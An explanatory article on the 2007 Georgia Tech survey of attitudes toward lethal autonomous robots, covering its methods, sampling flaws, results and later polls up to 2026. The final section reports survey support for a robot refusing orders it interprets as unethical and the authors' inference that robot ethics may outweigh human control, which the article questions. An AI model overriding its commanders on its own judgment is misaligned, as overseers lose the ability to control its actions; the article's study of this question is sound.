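# The Georgia Tech survey of attitudes toward lethal autonomous robots (2007)

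## How the survey was made and who answered it

In 2007 Lilia Moshkina and Ronald Arkin, of Georgia Tech's Mobile Robot Laboratory, ran an online survey about the use of lethal robots in war and analysed the answers of 430 people. Its best-known result is that acceptance fell as control shifted from humans to machines. Averaged over six military tasks, 85% of respondents accepted a human soldier, 73% a robot under a human's direct authority, and 51% a robot that makes its own decisions, including about lethal force.

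In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (2007), the technical report with the full results, Moshkina and Arkin noted that armed unmanned systems were in service, or soon would be, in Afghanistan and Iraq, on the Israeli-Palestinian border and in the Korean Demilitarized Zone. They expected such machines to become more autonomous as humans moved further from the decisions. In a 2008 conference paper on robotics researchers alone, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems: The Roboticist Demographic*, they wrote that they knew of no earlier formal survey of this kind.

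### The Army project

The survey was one half of "An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment", a project for the US Army Research Office. Georgia Tech's *Robot Ethics Proposal Funded By DoD* (2006) reports an award of $290,000 over three years. Arkin, who led the project, posed two questions: "What is acceptable?", which the survey was to answer, and "What can be done?", which was for engineers. His answer to the second was an "artificial conscience", software that would keep a robot within the laws of war (international rules such as the Geneva Conventions) and the rules of engagement (a military's own orders on when and how its forces may use force). In the project's later years, this work produced the ethical governor, a component meant to block any lethal action that would break those rules.

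Arkin had a stake in the answers. *Lethality and Autonomous Robots*, a 2007 symposium paper he wrote with Moshkina while the survey was still open, set out the thesis that robots could ultimately be more humane than human beings in war. It cited the abuses at Abu Ghraib and Haditha in Iraq as examples of human failure. Arkin and Moshkina took no formal position in the paper on whether lethal autonomous robots are appropriate, and they withheld early results to avoid biasing people who had yet to respond.

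### The questionnaire

The results depend heavily on what respondents understood by "autonomous robot", so Moshkina and Arkin gave three definitions at the start of the main section and repeated them on each of its pages. They defined a robot as an automated machine or vehicle that can perceive, reason and act independently. A robot acting as an extension of a human soldier was under a human's direct authority, including over the use of lethal force. An autonomous robot needed no direct human involvement beyond a high-level mission, within which it could make its own decisions, including about lethal force, without a human's direct authorisation.

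A machine that picks its own targets while a human watches and can call off the attack fits neither of these two definitions of a robot well, so the answers don't directly measure opinion on supervised weapons. Most of the questionnaire compares a human soldier, a robot as an extension of a soldier, and an autonomous robot, a comparison the authors called "level of autonomy".

The survey had 45 questions in three parts. The short opening part came before the definitions so that it could record what people already knew about robots and how they already felt about soldiers and robots killing in war. The main part, questions 6 to 22, covered the tasks and military operations in which soldiers and robots might be acceptable, the standards of ethical conduct, the refusal of orders and the responsibility for lethal mistakes. It also covered the benefits and dangers of military robots, whether they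 would make wars easier to start, and whether emotions such as guilt would be useful in a military robot. The last part asked respondents their age, gender and education, where they grew up, how spiritual they were, and what experience they had with robots, firearms, policymaking and the armed forces. It ended with an open question for comments.

Most of the attitude questions used five-point scales. On the acceptance questions, the scale ran from "Strongly Agree" (1) to "Strongly Disagree" (5), so a lower average means more acceptance. The reported acceptance percentages include everyone who chose "Agree" or "Strongly Agree". Respondents could also choose "No Opinion/Don't Know", which Moshkina and Arkin generally treated as missing data.

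Twenty people, including members of all four target groups, tested the questionnaire before the survey opened. The researchers used their answers, and interviews with some of them, to make minor fixes and better estimate how long it took to complete. MountainRunner's *Two surveys on robots and war*, a blog post inviting readers to take part, gave the time as 15 to 25 minutes.

People may judge a robot differently when they have just judged a soldier, so the researchers made two versions of the questionnaire and assigned respondents to them at random. One version asked about the soldier first, then the robot as an extension of the soldier, then the autonomous robot. The other reversed the order. The researchers checked the roboticists' answers with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which tests whether the average answers of groups differ by more than chance would produce, and found no statistically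 significant effect of order. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one found, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The p-values were above 0.18 for the questions on tasks and operations and above 0.06 for those on responsibility. No such check was reported for the other groups. Both versions showed all three questions on one page, so respondents could see that they were rating soldiers against robots, whatever the order.

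### Recruitment and response

Moshkina and Arkin reached roboticists most thoroughly. They advertised in the newsletter and magazine of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, the field's professional body, and posted to two robotics newsgroups. They also gave out handouts at two research conferences and the RoboCup robot competition, and put links on the laboratory's website and Arkin's own page. When they wrote the symposium paper, they had already distributed the survey to robotics researchers but were still discussing how to reach everyone else.

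The researchers sought policymakers, people with military experience and members of the general public through a loose mix of discussion groups on MySpace, Yahoo and Google, other newsgroups, Georgia Tech's student officer training corps, and Arkin's talks and conversations. Articles in *The Economist*, *Der Spiegel* and *Military History* and on a BBC website also publicized the survey. The researchers sent no bulk email because they feared looking like spammers.

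People who saw one of these notices had to fill in a short form and confirm that they were at least 18 before they were emailed a personal link to the survey. With these links, the authors could see which channels worked and make it harder for people to answer twice or for automated programs to fill in the survey. The only exceptions were 268 state legislators in Georgia and Oregon, whom the authors emailed directly.

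By the time the survey closed in October 2007, 634 people had asked for a link. Sixteen of their email addresses were invalid, and 504 of the 618 people who were sent invitations successfully responded (82%). Of the 268 legislators, 13 responded (5%). The researchers judged 430 of the 517 total responses complete enough to use.

The 82% response rate covers only people who had already asked to take part. Nobody knows how many others saw an announcement and ignored it. NORC, a US survey research organisation, says in its guidance on survey panels that the most typical misuse of a response rate is to report one stage of recruitment as if there were no others. Moshkina and Arkin reported each stage, but quoting the 82% alone would be misleading. The number of people approached is known only for the legislators, 95% of whom did not respond.

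### The 430 respondents

Moshkina and Arkin sorted respondents into four "community types" based on self-reported experience. The general public consisted of those who reported no experience in robotics research, policymaking or the military.

| Community type | Respondents | Share of the 430 |
|---|---|---|
| Roboticists | 234 | 54% |
| Military | 127 | 30% |
| Policymakers | 69 | 16% |
| General public | 116 | 27% |
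| Sum of the groups | 546 | 127% |

The four groups add up to 546, more than the 430 respondents, because one person could belong to several groups. The 116 members of the public by definition belonged to no other group, so all the overlap was among the other 314 respondents. Among the roboticists, 27% (about 63 people) also had military experience and 16% (about 37) had policymaking experience. Roboticists therefore made up about half of the military group and slightly more than half of the policymakers. Because the groups share so many members, comparing them probably makes the professions look more alike than they are.

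At most 13 of the 69 respondents classed as policymakers can have come from the legislators who were emailed. The other 56 or more found the survey some other way and were classed as policymakers because they said they had policymaking experience. The group's answers are therefore poor evidence of what elected representatives thought.

The sample was also unusual in that 89% of respondents were men, 43% were between 21 and 30 years old, and only 5% had no higher education. Just over half (55%) grew up in the United States. Nearly all (95%) had a positive or very positive attitude toward technology, and 86% felt the same way about robots. Because 54% were roboticists, the figures for "all respondents" are weighted toward roboticists' views and don't estimate public opinion in any country.

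### What the sample can support

Moshkina and Arkin said they lacked the resources to mail the questionnaire to a random sample, and they acknowledged that their sample did not fully represent the populations they had in mind. One problem they named was coverage error, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Standard Definitions* (2016) traces to members of a population who have no known chance of entering the sample. People without internet access could not take part, and people who did not read the right magazines or newsgroups were unlikely to hear of the survey. The other problem was self-selection, since the people who answered were those interested enough to ask to take part. For these reasons, they called their data mostly descriptive and qualitative.

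Self-selection could have biased the sample in either direction. *No Evil Robots*, a web page that urged robotics researchers not to build autonomous weapons, linked to the survey, and readers who agreed with the page had an obvious reason to follow the link. By contrast, in an interview in the October 2007 issue of *Military History*, republished by HistoryNet, Arkin said that the survey was under way and that robots would one day exercise better ethical judgment on the battlefield than human soldiers. The number of respondents who came from each source is unknown, as is whether any opposing biases cancelled out.

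The authors ran statistical tests only on the roboticists, because they assumed that practically all roboticists had internet access and that the advertising had reached a large part of the profession. These assumptions address coverage but not self-selection, since roboticists who saw the advertising still chose whether to answer. Those with strong feelings about weapons, for or against, had more reason to spend twenty minutes on the questions than colleagues who had never thought about the subject.

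OPRE (2024), a research office in the US government, calls the chance that a given person joins an opt-in sample "unknown (and unknowable)", and notes that methods for correcting the bias rest on strong assumptions. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes the position of the American Association for Public Opinion Research that a margin of sampling error for a self-identified sample is misleading. The same objection applies to most of the p-values in the roboticist analysis if they are read as describing roboticists in general. The check on question order is safer, because the researchers assigned the two versions at random. The comparison between respondents who grew up in the United States and those who grew up elsewhere doesn't rest on random assignment. Any difference describes the 234 people who answered, and whether it holds for the profession is a matter of judgment.

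People who started the survey and gave up are another possible source of bias. Moshkina and Arkin excluded 87 responses that lacked the information needed to place the person in a group. About 37 of these people (43%) stopped at the start of the main part, at the questions on where it would be acceptable to use soldiers and robots. Another 21 or so (24%) left right after the consent form. Only one person answered everything else and then skipped the personal questions. Moshkina and Arkin concluded that most of those who gave up were uncomfortable with the subject, and that the length of the survey did not seem to be a problem. That may be right, but the first page of the main part also asked for eighteen ratings, six tasks for each of three levels of autonomy, and people who were bored by the sight of them would have quit at the same point.

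If discomfort was the reason, and all 37 would have rejected autonomous robots in every task, including them would lower the average acceptance across tasks from 51% (about 219 of 430 respondents) to about 47% (219 of 467). If all 37 had accepted, it would have been about 55%. The narrow majority could therefore become a minority, which is a reason not to rely on the word "majority", but the figure changes by only about four points. The people who never asked for a link could change it much more, and there is no way to calculate a limit on their effect.

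### Publication and later claims

The symposium paper of June 2007 described the survey's method but gave no results. The technical report followed later that year, and the conference paper on roboticists appeared in June 2008. That same month, *IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, which had carried the call for participants a year earlier, printed a four-page news item, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. The survey was the basis for a chapter, "What People Think", in Arkin's 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

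Arkin closed the project in September 2009 with a final report to the Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin 2009). The final report lists the conference paper as peer-reviewed and the technical report as a manuscript, so the comparison of all four groups comes from the less formal publication. It also says the survey closed on 20 October 2007, while the technical report gives 27 October. Its summary of the results describes the typical respondent as a young, educated American or Western European man who liked technology, but leaves out the warnings about coverage error and self-selection. The summary also presents the differences by upbringing, firearms experience and spirituality as findings about "participants", although the tests for these differences covered only roboticists.

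Arkin wrote that the survey results mapped out the choices in deploying robotic weapons, "whereby the military can judiciously determine its most effective and appropriate usage". A volunteer sample made up mostly of roboticists cannot support that claim. It records what several hundred interested people found acceptable and provides no evidence on which uses would be effective. Georgia Tech had already quoted Arkin saying almost the same thing in July 2006, when the project had just won its funding and nobody had yet answered a question.

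## Whether killing by robots was acceptable

The 51% acceptance of autonomous robots is an average over six military roles, two of which consist largely of keeping watch. When Moshkina and Arkin asked whether it was acceptable for such a robot to take human life, only 33% agreed. The 33% is the better measure of support for lethal autonomy, though it applies only to robots assumed to obey the laws of war.

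### Employing a robot and letting it kill

In the roles questions, respondents said how strongly they agreed that it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot as an extension of a soldier, and an autonomous robot in each of six roles. In the situations questions, they said whether it was acceptable for each of the three to take human life in four kinds of military operation. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

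| | Human soldier | Robot as an extension of a soldier | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Employment, average of six roles** | **85%** | **73%** | **51%** |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Sentry duty | 88% | 87% | 73% |
| Hostage rescue | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| Direct combat | 81% | 68% | 40% |
| Prison guard | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| **Taking human life, average of four situations** | **68%** | **56%** | **33%** |
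| Open war on home territory | 83% | 66% | 41% |
| Open war on foreign territory | 72% | 60% | 38% |
| Covert operations on foreign territory | 59% | 52% | 30% |
| Covert operations on home territory | 58% | 46% | 22% |

Reconnaissance and sentry duty raise the autonomous robot's average acceptance, which is only 38% over the other four roles. The sentry item read "Day/night sentry/perimeter surveillance", so respondents may have pictured a robot that keeps watch but doesn't shoot anyone. In direct combat, the role closest to what people usually mean by a lethal robot, 40% accepted an autonomous robot. An average of 39% accepted killing by one in open war. Acceptance on an ordinary battlefield was therefore about four in ten on two differently worded questions. Over all four situations, 56% disagreed with letting an autonomous robot take life, and 36% disagreed strongly.

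About 20% of respondents objected to killing even by a human soldier acting within the laws of war. They make up at most a little more than a third of those who objected to killing by a robot, so most of the robot's opponents objected specifically to a robot doing the killing.

Replacing the soldier with a robot under human authority lowered acceptance by 12 points, both for employment and for killing. Giving the robot authority over lethal force lowered it by another 22 or 23. The drop from soldier to autonomous robot varied widely by task, from 6 points for reconnaissance to 41 for direct combat, 49 for crowd control and 51 for hostage rescue. Moshkina and Arkin suggested that respondents disliked using robots where force might be used on non-combatants. This is consistent with the results for crowd control and hostage rescue, but the drop for direct combat suggests that many also objected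 to a robot deciding to kill combatants.

For covert operations abroad, 52% accepted a robot under human authority, fewer than in either kind of open war. The researchers also suggested that this might be the most favourable setting for introducing such robots, because acceptance was only 7 points lower than for a soldier. This suggestion is less convincing, since the gap was small mainly because fewer people accepted the soldier.

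All the questions about situations specified killing "in a manner consistent with the existing laws of war". In the questions about roles, Moshkina and Arkin added "operating under the same rules of engagement as for a human soldier" only for the autonomous robot, as they explained in the 2008 paper. Respondents were therefore judging a robot that follows the rules, which is what Arkin's project was trying to build. The answers don't measure acceptance of a robot that might break the rules, which would presumably be lower.

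### Differences between groups

The general public accepted autonomous robots least and policymakers accepted them most.

| Community type | Soldier, employment | Autonomous robot, employment | Soldier, taking life | Autonomous robot, taking life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 80% | 43% | 64% | 25% |
| Roboticists | 86% | 53% | 65% | 31% |
| Military | 87% | 55% | 79% | 44% |
| Policymakers | 92% | 62% | 81% | 45% |

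Most of this disagreement was about killing in war generally rather than killing by robots. Policymakers were 20 percentage points more willing than the public to let an autonomous robot kill, but they were also 17 points more willing to let a soldier do so. In every group, acceptance of killing was 34 to 39 points lower for an autonomous robot than for a soldier. Roboticists were close to the military group on employing autonomous robots and closer to the public on letting them kill. Small differences mean little here because each of the 69 policymakers accounts for more than one percentage point of that group's result.

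The roboticists' average scores follow the same order. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), employing a soldier averaged 1.8, a robot as an extension of the soldier 2.1, and an autonomous robot 2.8. For taking human life, the averages were 2.3, 2.7 and 3.5, so the roboticists leaned against letting an autonomous robot kill.

Where roboticists grew up made nearly as much difference. Across human soldiers and both kinds of robot, those raised in the United States averaged 1.9 on employment and 2.4 on killing, while those raised elsewhere averaged 2.5 and 3.3. The gap appeared for human soldiers too, so American enthusiasm for robots can't fully explain it.

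Roboticists with more firearms experience, and those who described themselves as more spiritual, were also more accepting overall. Moshkina and Arkin tested upbringing, firearms experience and spirituality separately, so if the Americans in the sample also had more firearms experience and were more spiritual, the results can't show which of the three mattered. The averages for firearms experience on the killing questions, 2.4 and 3.3, are identical to those for upbringing, which may be a copying error.

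### Expected benefits and harms

Respondents also rated six possible benefits of military robots and six matching dangers. The clearest benefit was saving soldiers' lives, which 79% expected to a significant or very significant extent, while 46% saw a comparable risk to soldiers. More respondents saw a significant risk to civilian lives (67%) than a significant chance of saving them (53%). Since these figures total 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have expected both. Most respondents evidently did not believe that civilians would be safer, despite Arkin's thesis that robots could behave more humanely than soldiers.

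Policymakers were the group most willing to accept autonomous robots but also the most likely to see a risk to civilians (74%), so acceptance evidently did not require a belief that the robots would be harmless. The military group was the least likely to see that risk (58%).

More respondents expected lower costs (45%) than higher ones (21%), and more expected better battlefield outcomes (43%) than worse ones (29%). They split almost evenly on whether robots would reduce or increase friendly fire. Most expected less psychological trauma among soldiers (62%), and only 17% expected more. The 62% comes from the technical report's table and chart. Its text says 72%, but the lower figure is almost certainly right, since no group exceeded 66%.

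Some 69% of respondents thought robots would make wars easier to start, including 41% who chose "Much Easier", and only 5% thought they would make wars harder to start. The public was the most pessimistic (74%), but 61% of policymakers and 62% of the military group agreed. Moshkina and Arkin connected this view with the hope of saving soldiers, since a government that expects fewer losses may be more willing to fight. The questions about acceptance covered only conduct within a war, so someone could accept lawful killing by a robot and still fear that robots would bring more wars.

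### Later polls and experiments

Later researchers mostly asked about autonomous weapons without comparing them with human soldiers. In May 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling company YouGov, using a sample matched on characteristics such as age, income, party and military status. She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed autonomous weapons, 26% favoured them at least somewhat and 18% were unsure. Supporters' most common reason was protecting troops, in line with the benefit that Georgia Tech's respondents rated highest.

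Carpenter's military respondents differed sharply from those in the Georgia Tech survey. According to the university's news release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), 73% of active-duty personnel and 63% of veterans opposed the weapons. A sample of 1,000 can have included only a few active-duty troops, so the 73% is imprecise, but the result for veterans also shows majority opposition. In the Georgia Tech survey, people with military experience were more accepting than the public. About half of them were also roboticists, and they were told that the robot would obey the law. Either fact could explain the difference, and neither survey can show which military group was more typical.

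The largest polls came from Ipsos, a market research company working for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban. Ipsos asked how people felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign, reported that 61% of respondents in 26 countries were opposed in December 2018 and 22% were in support. Opposition ranged from 37% in India to 78% in Turkey. In December 2020, Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, and Human Rights Watch reported that 62% were opposed and 21% were in support. In ten of those countries, the samples were wealthier and better connected to the internet than the general population.

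When Ipsos asked opponents in 2020 what concerned them most, 66% said that machines should not be allowed to kill because it would cross a moral line, and 42% cited technical failures. An experiment reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) suggests that error matters more than these answers imply. Researchers gave 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents and had them choose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone. Most were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but preferences shifted rapidly towards it when the story gave it even a slightly lower risk of misidentifying targets. The shift shows that many would give up human control to get fewer mistakes, but not that they would approve of autonomous weapons in general, because they had to prefer one drone or the other.

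The acceptance figures in the 2007 Georgia Tech survey may be higher than they would have been without the promise that the robot would follow the laws of war. That promise is different from a promise that a robot will make fewer mistakes than a human, but both remove a practical reason to reject the robot.

The closest later counterparts to the roboticists are researchers surveyed in 2019 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 of them and received at least partial answers from 524 (17%), as reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organisation decided to work on such weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to. Zhang and colleagues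 asked about building the weapons, whereas Moshkina and Arkin asked about using them, so the percentages don't show that technical experts became more hostile. In both surveys, though, respondents objected mainly to killing, not to every military use of the technology.

### The nine-country survey of 2026

The broadest comparison comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Between late January and early March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 internet users for the study in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal and three lethal, and each set ranged from AI that supported human decisions to AI that acted alone.

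The ratings followed much the same order as in 2007. Americans gave an average of 5.2 to analysing satellite images for supply routes, 4.9 to identifying targets for air strikes, and 4.3 to a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. That system received the lowest rating in all nine countries. Removing the human also lowered support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. In the 2007 survey, autonomy had similarly reduced support for the robot only a little in reconnaissance but a great deal in combat.

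The overall level of support is harder to interpret. Average ratings of the autonomous defence system ranged from 3.9 in the United Kingdom to 5.1 in Taiwan, and only the British average was below 4, the middle of the scale. Yet respondents in the same survey strongly endorsed the principle that machines should never decide over life and death without human control, with average agreement ranging from 5.5 out of 7 in China to 6.2 in Germany. Many people must have endorsed the principle and still found the defence system fairly appropriate. The system's description may explain this, since it mentions defence and "enemy units" but not killing people.

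These averages also leave out some sceptics. About 12% of respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". People with stronger principled objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to be in this group. In France, 28.5% said they could not assess any of the six.

Jungherr and colleagues then looked at what predicted support for military AI. The strongest predictor was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support. Willingness to use military force came next, at 0.17. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together, but it clearly predicted opposition to the autonomous lethal system.

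Nearly all respondents to the Georgia Tech survey liked technology. If liking technology was linked to greater acceptance in 2007, as it was in these results, the sample would have been more accepting than the public at large. The link with attitudes to force also fits the 2007 survey, where the groups most accepting of killing by soldiers were also the most accepting of killing by robots. The gap between Americans and others did not recur. Average American support for the six uses was near the middle of the nine countries, below Spain, Taiwan and China.

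The older questionnaire was better designed in one respect, because Moshkina and Arkin kept the task the same and changed only who carried it out. The 2026 survey paired each level of automation with a different task, so a lower rating could reflect the task as well as the loss of human control. The 2026 survey also had no human soldier as a baseline.

### Why the percentages do not form a trend

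| Year | Respondents | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 430 volunteers, over half of them roboticists | An autonomous robot taking life within the laws of war | 33% accepted, 56% rejected |
| 2013 | 1,000 Americans | Completely autonomous weapons in war | 26% in favour, 55% opposed |
| 2018 | People in 26 countries | Lethal autonomous weapons in war | 22% in favour, 61% opposed |
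| 2019 | 524 machine-learning researchers | Other researchers working on such weapons | 58% strongly opposed |
| 2020 | Nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries | Lethal autonomous weapons in war | 21% in favour, 62% opposed |
| 2026 | 9,000 internet users in nine countries | A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention | National averages of 3.9 to 5.1 out of 7 |

The apparent fall in support until 2020 and the recovery afterward may not reflect a change in opinion, because the populations, questions and scales all changed, and any one of those changes could produce differences of this size. The 2018 and 2020 Ipsos polls are the only pair in the table similar enough to compare, and they show no real movement. Even similar polls can give very different results. Opposition in China rose by 24 points between Ipsos's polls of January 2017 and December 2018, which asked slightly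 different questions. Human Rights Watch took the overall rise in opposition between those polls, from 56% to 61%, as a sign that public sentiment was hardening, but the later poll also covered three more countries.

People accept machines that gather information more readily than machines that kill, and they are least comfortable when a machine kills without a human decision. The same order appeared among volunteers in 2007 and in national samples in 2026, which makes it much more trustworthy than any single percentage.

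### Polls as evidence of public conscience

Campaigners have used such polls to argue that using autonomous weapons would violate the Martens Clause if most people find them abhorrent. The clause, which appears in the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions, says that people in cases not covered by existing law remain protected by "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience". Carpenter presented her 2013 results as support for a ban partly on this ground.

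In their paper on autonomous weapons, *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon defend the use of public opinion but criticise many of the polls. They argue that new weapons are a matter of democratic and humanitarian concern, and that the Martens Clause gives the public a say where the law is unclear. Diplomats talk of keeping "meaningful human control" over lethal force but do not agree on what it means, and Millar and Moon think public views should help define it.

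Millar and Moon's main criticism is that a question about a particular use of a weapon may measure opinions of the use instead of the weapon. For example, people could agree that the government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism without knowing what a phased cyclotron is. Mentioning terrorists may also make people angry and more willing to approve any weapon. Millar and Moon therefore prefer questions about the technology itself, with a short explanation, and consider Carpenter's poll well designed.

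Millar and Moon also single out the Georgia Tech survey, arguing that Moshkina and Arkin may have led people to imagine the autonomous robot as a kind of soldier by asking about a soldier first. They don't mention the version with the order reversed, which made no significant difference among roboticists. Their worry still has some force, because respondents to both versions saw soldiers and robots side by side. But the comparison also makes it possible to separate dislike of robots from dislike of killing, which a question about autonomous weapons alone can't do. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whose own polls Millar and Moon criticise, objected similarly to questions asked "in a vacuum", which he said also invite people to think of films like *The Terminator*.

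In the 2026 survey, people overwhelmingly wanted a human to decide over life and death when asked about the principle, but they were on average mildly favourable to a particular defence system in eight of nine countries. The Martens Clause has no rule for deciding which answer counts as the public conscience. The polls are good evidence of a widely held moral view that humans should control killing. They are much weaker evidence for banning every weapon that can attack without a human decision, particularly if, as *Algorithmic Aversion?* suggests, many opponents would change their minds about a machine that made fewer mistakes.

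## Higher ethical standards and the refusal of orders

Sixty-six percent of respondents wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than human soldiers, and 59% thought a robot should be able to refuse an order it interpreted as unethical. Both questions were in a part of the questionnaire about what ethical conduct in war would require of a robot. Respondents could understand them in several ways, so the results are less clear than they appear.

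### What counted as ethical conduct

Moshkina and Arkin listed four kinds of standards and asked whether acting ethically in war means following each one. They asked this about human soldiers and about autonomous robots. The table gives the share of respondents who answered "Yes".

| Standard | Human soldier | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of war | 95% | 84% |
| Rules of engagement | 83% | 76% |
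| Military code of conduct | 81% | 70% |
| Additional moral standards | 77% | 60% |
| Average | 84% | 72% |

Support fell as the standards became less specific. Moshkina and Arkin pointed out that the laws of war are written down and internationally agreed, while additional moral standards are harder to specify and more open to interpretation. Average support hardly differed among the four groups of respondents, ranging from 83% to 87% for soldiers and from 72% to 74% for robots.

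Every standard received fewer "Yes" answers for robots than for soldiers, which is odd if most people wanted robots to behave better. Moshkina and Arkin suggested that a somewhat different set of standards might suit robots. A "No" could also mean that following the rules isn't enough to make a robot ethical, or that a machine carrying out its program doesn't act ethically at all. The questionnaire had no follow-up question to distinguish between these views.

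### Higher standards than a soldier's

The next question began "If robots could act ethically in warfare" and asked what standards they should then meet.

| Community type | Higher than a soldier | Same | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Roboticists | 67% | 32% | 2% |
| Policymakers | 62% | 37% | 1% |
| Military | 58% | 39% | 3% |
| All respondents | 66% | 32% | 2% |

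Hardly anyone was willing to accept lower standards. The differences between groups are less certain. The largest is between the public (70% of 116 people) and the military (58% of 127), who can be compared directly because nobody belonged to both groups. Moshkina and Arkin did not test this difference, but a standard test for two proportions divides the 12-point gap by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, which is about 6.2 points. This gives a z-score of about 1.94 and a p-value of about 0.05.

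That is borderline, and rounding makes it look slightly stronger than it is. If everyone in both groups answered, the only whole numbers of people that fit the percentages are 81 and 74, which give a z-score of 1.87 and a p-value of 0.06. Picking the largest of several gaps also makes a chance result more likely. The samples were not random, but the evidence would be weak even if they had been.

Roboticists' answers differed significantly by where they were raised and by their experience with firearms, but not by spirituality. On a scale where 1 meant higher standards, 2 the same and 3 lower, those raised in the United States averaged 1.42 and those raised elsewhere 1.27 (p < 0.016). If about 2% of each group chose "lower", as among roboticists overall, then roughly 60% of those raised in the United States and 75% of the others wanted higher standards. Roboticists with more firearms experience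 averaged 1.45 and those with less averaged 1.25 (p < 0.003).

### Three meanings of "higher"

A higher standard could mean stricter rules, fewer permitted errors, or better compliance with the rules soldiers already have. Suppose soldiers at a checkpoint may fire on a car only if it ignores a warning and they have good reason to believe it is attacking. A car ignores the warning and keeps coming.

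- **Stricter rules:** The robot must hold its fire until someone in the car shoots, even if waiting means that the robot is destroyed.
- **Fewer errors:** The robot has the same rules as the soldiers but must mistake harmless drivers for attackers less often, perhaps once in 1,000 cars where soldiers do so once in 100.
- **Better compliance:** The robot never fires out of fear or anger at a driver it has judged harmless, but it may misjudge drivers as often as soldiers do.

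These demands call for different robots. Stricter rules require new instructions, fewer errors require better sensors and much more testing, and better compliance requires software that reliably blocks a forbidden shot. A robot could obey its rules perfectly and still kill many innocent drivers because it mistook their phones for detonators. Someone who wanted any of the three would have chosen "higher", so the 66% figure doesn't show which kind of robot respondents had in mind.

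Arkin mostly took higher ethical standards to mean better compliance with the existing laws of war. He wrote in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that he did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical, only to comply better than soldiers do. To show how much room there was for improvement, he cited a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of the troops reported mistreating noncombatants, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not commit to reporting a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

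But Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) also argued for a stricter rule in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, under which an ethical robot must value civilian lives above its own existence and cannot use self-defence to excuse civilian deaths. A robot alone at the checkpoint could therefore risk waiting. They still allowed a robot to defend human soldiers under attack, so a robot guarding a checkpoint alongside soldiers would lose much of this advantage.

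Respondents could also want higher standards for robots without approving of their use. They had to suppose that robots could act ethically, and a person who wanted no armed robots at all could still answer that any robot sent to war should meet a very high standard. On average, 56% rejected killing by an autonomous robot and 66% wanted higher standards. These shares add up to 122%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have held both views. Of the groups surveyed, the public was the least willing to accept autonomous robots and the most likely to want higher standards.

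In their conference paper, Moshkina and Arkin wrote that robots would have to meet the same or higher standards "if they are to be accepted". That is plausible, but they did not ask respondents whether meeting a higher standard would change their minds about using the robots.

### Refusing an order

Respondents then said whether they agreed that an autonomous robot should be able to refuse a commander's order that "it interprets to be unethical".

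| Community type | Agree | Disagree | Neither | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 65% | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| Military | 60% | 27% | 9% | 5% |
| Roboticists | 56% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Policymakers | 49% | 36% | 7% | 7% |
| All respondents | 59% | 25% | 10% | 6% |

Policymakers were the most willing to accept autonomous robots but the least willing to let them refuse orders. Similarly, roboticists raised in the United States were more accepting of military robots than those raised elsewhere but less favourable to refusal, averaging 3.0 (neutral on the five-point scale) against 2.3 (on the side of agreement) (p < 0.001). Roboticists with more firearms experience were also less favourable to refusal, averaging 2.8 against 2.4 (p < 0.023). Perhaps some people accepted the robots partly because they expected them to obey. The military group doesn't fit this explanation well, since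 it was relatively accepting of the robots and also mostly in favour of refusal.

The published results contain two inconsistencies. A caption in the technical report's appendix lists the military as the group least likely to allow refusal, but the report's table and main text show it was policymakers. The conference paper also puts agreement among roboticists at 66%, ten points above the technical report's figure.

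The 56% figure is almost certainly correct. The technical report's percentages for roboticists already add up to 99%, so a figure of 66% would bring the total to 109%. The overall result of 59% is also more consistent with 56%. If 66% of roboticists had agreed, only about 30% of the 80 respondents who were neither roboticists nor members of the public could have agreed. With 56%, that share is about 59%, which is much closer to the results for the military and policymakers.

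### Ethics and human control

Moshkina and Arkin inferred from the 59% that a robot's ethical conduct may matter more than keeping it under human control. Arkin repeated the inference in his final report to the Army. The inference is stronger than the answers justify, because the question did not mention what happens when the robot's judgment is wrong. A robot that mistakes a lawful order for an unethical one might abandon soldiers who need its help. Respondents who pictured a robot correctly refusing to massacre civilians were not weighing ethics against control in general.

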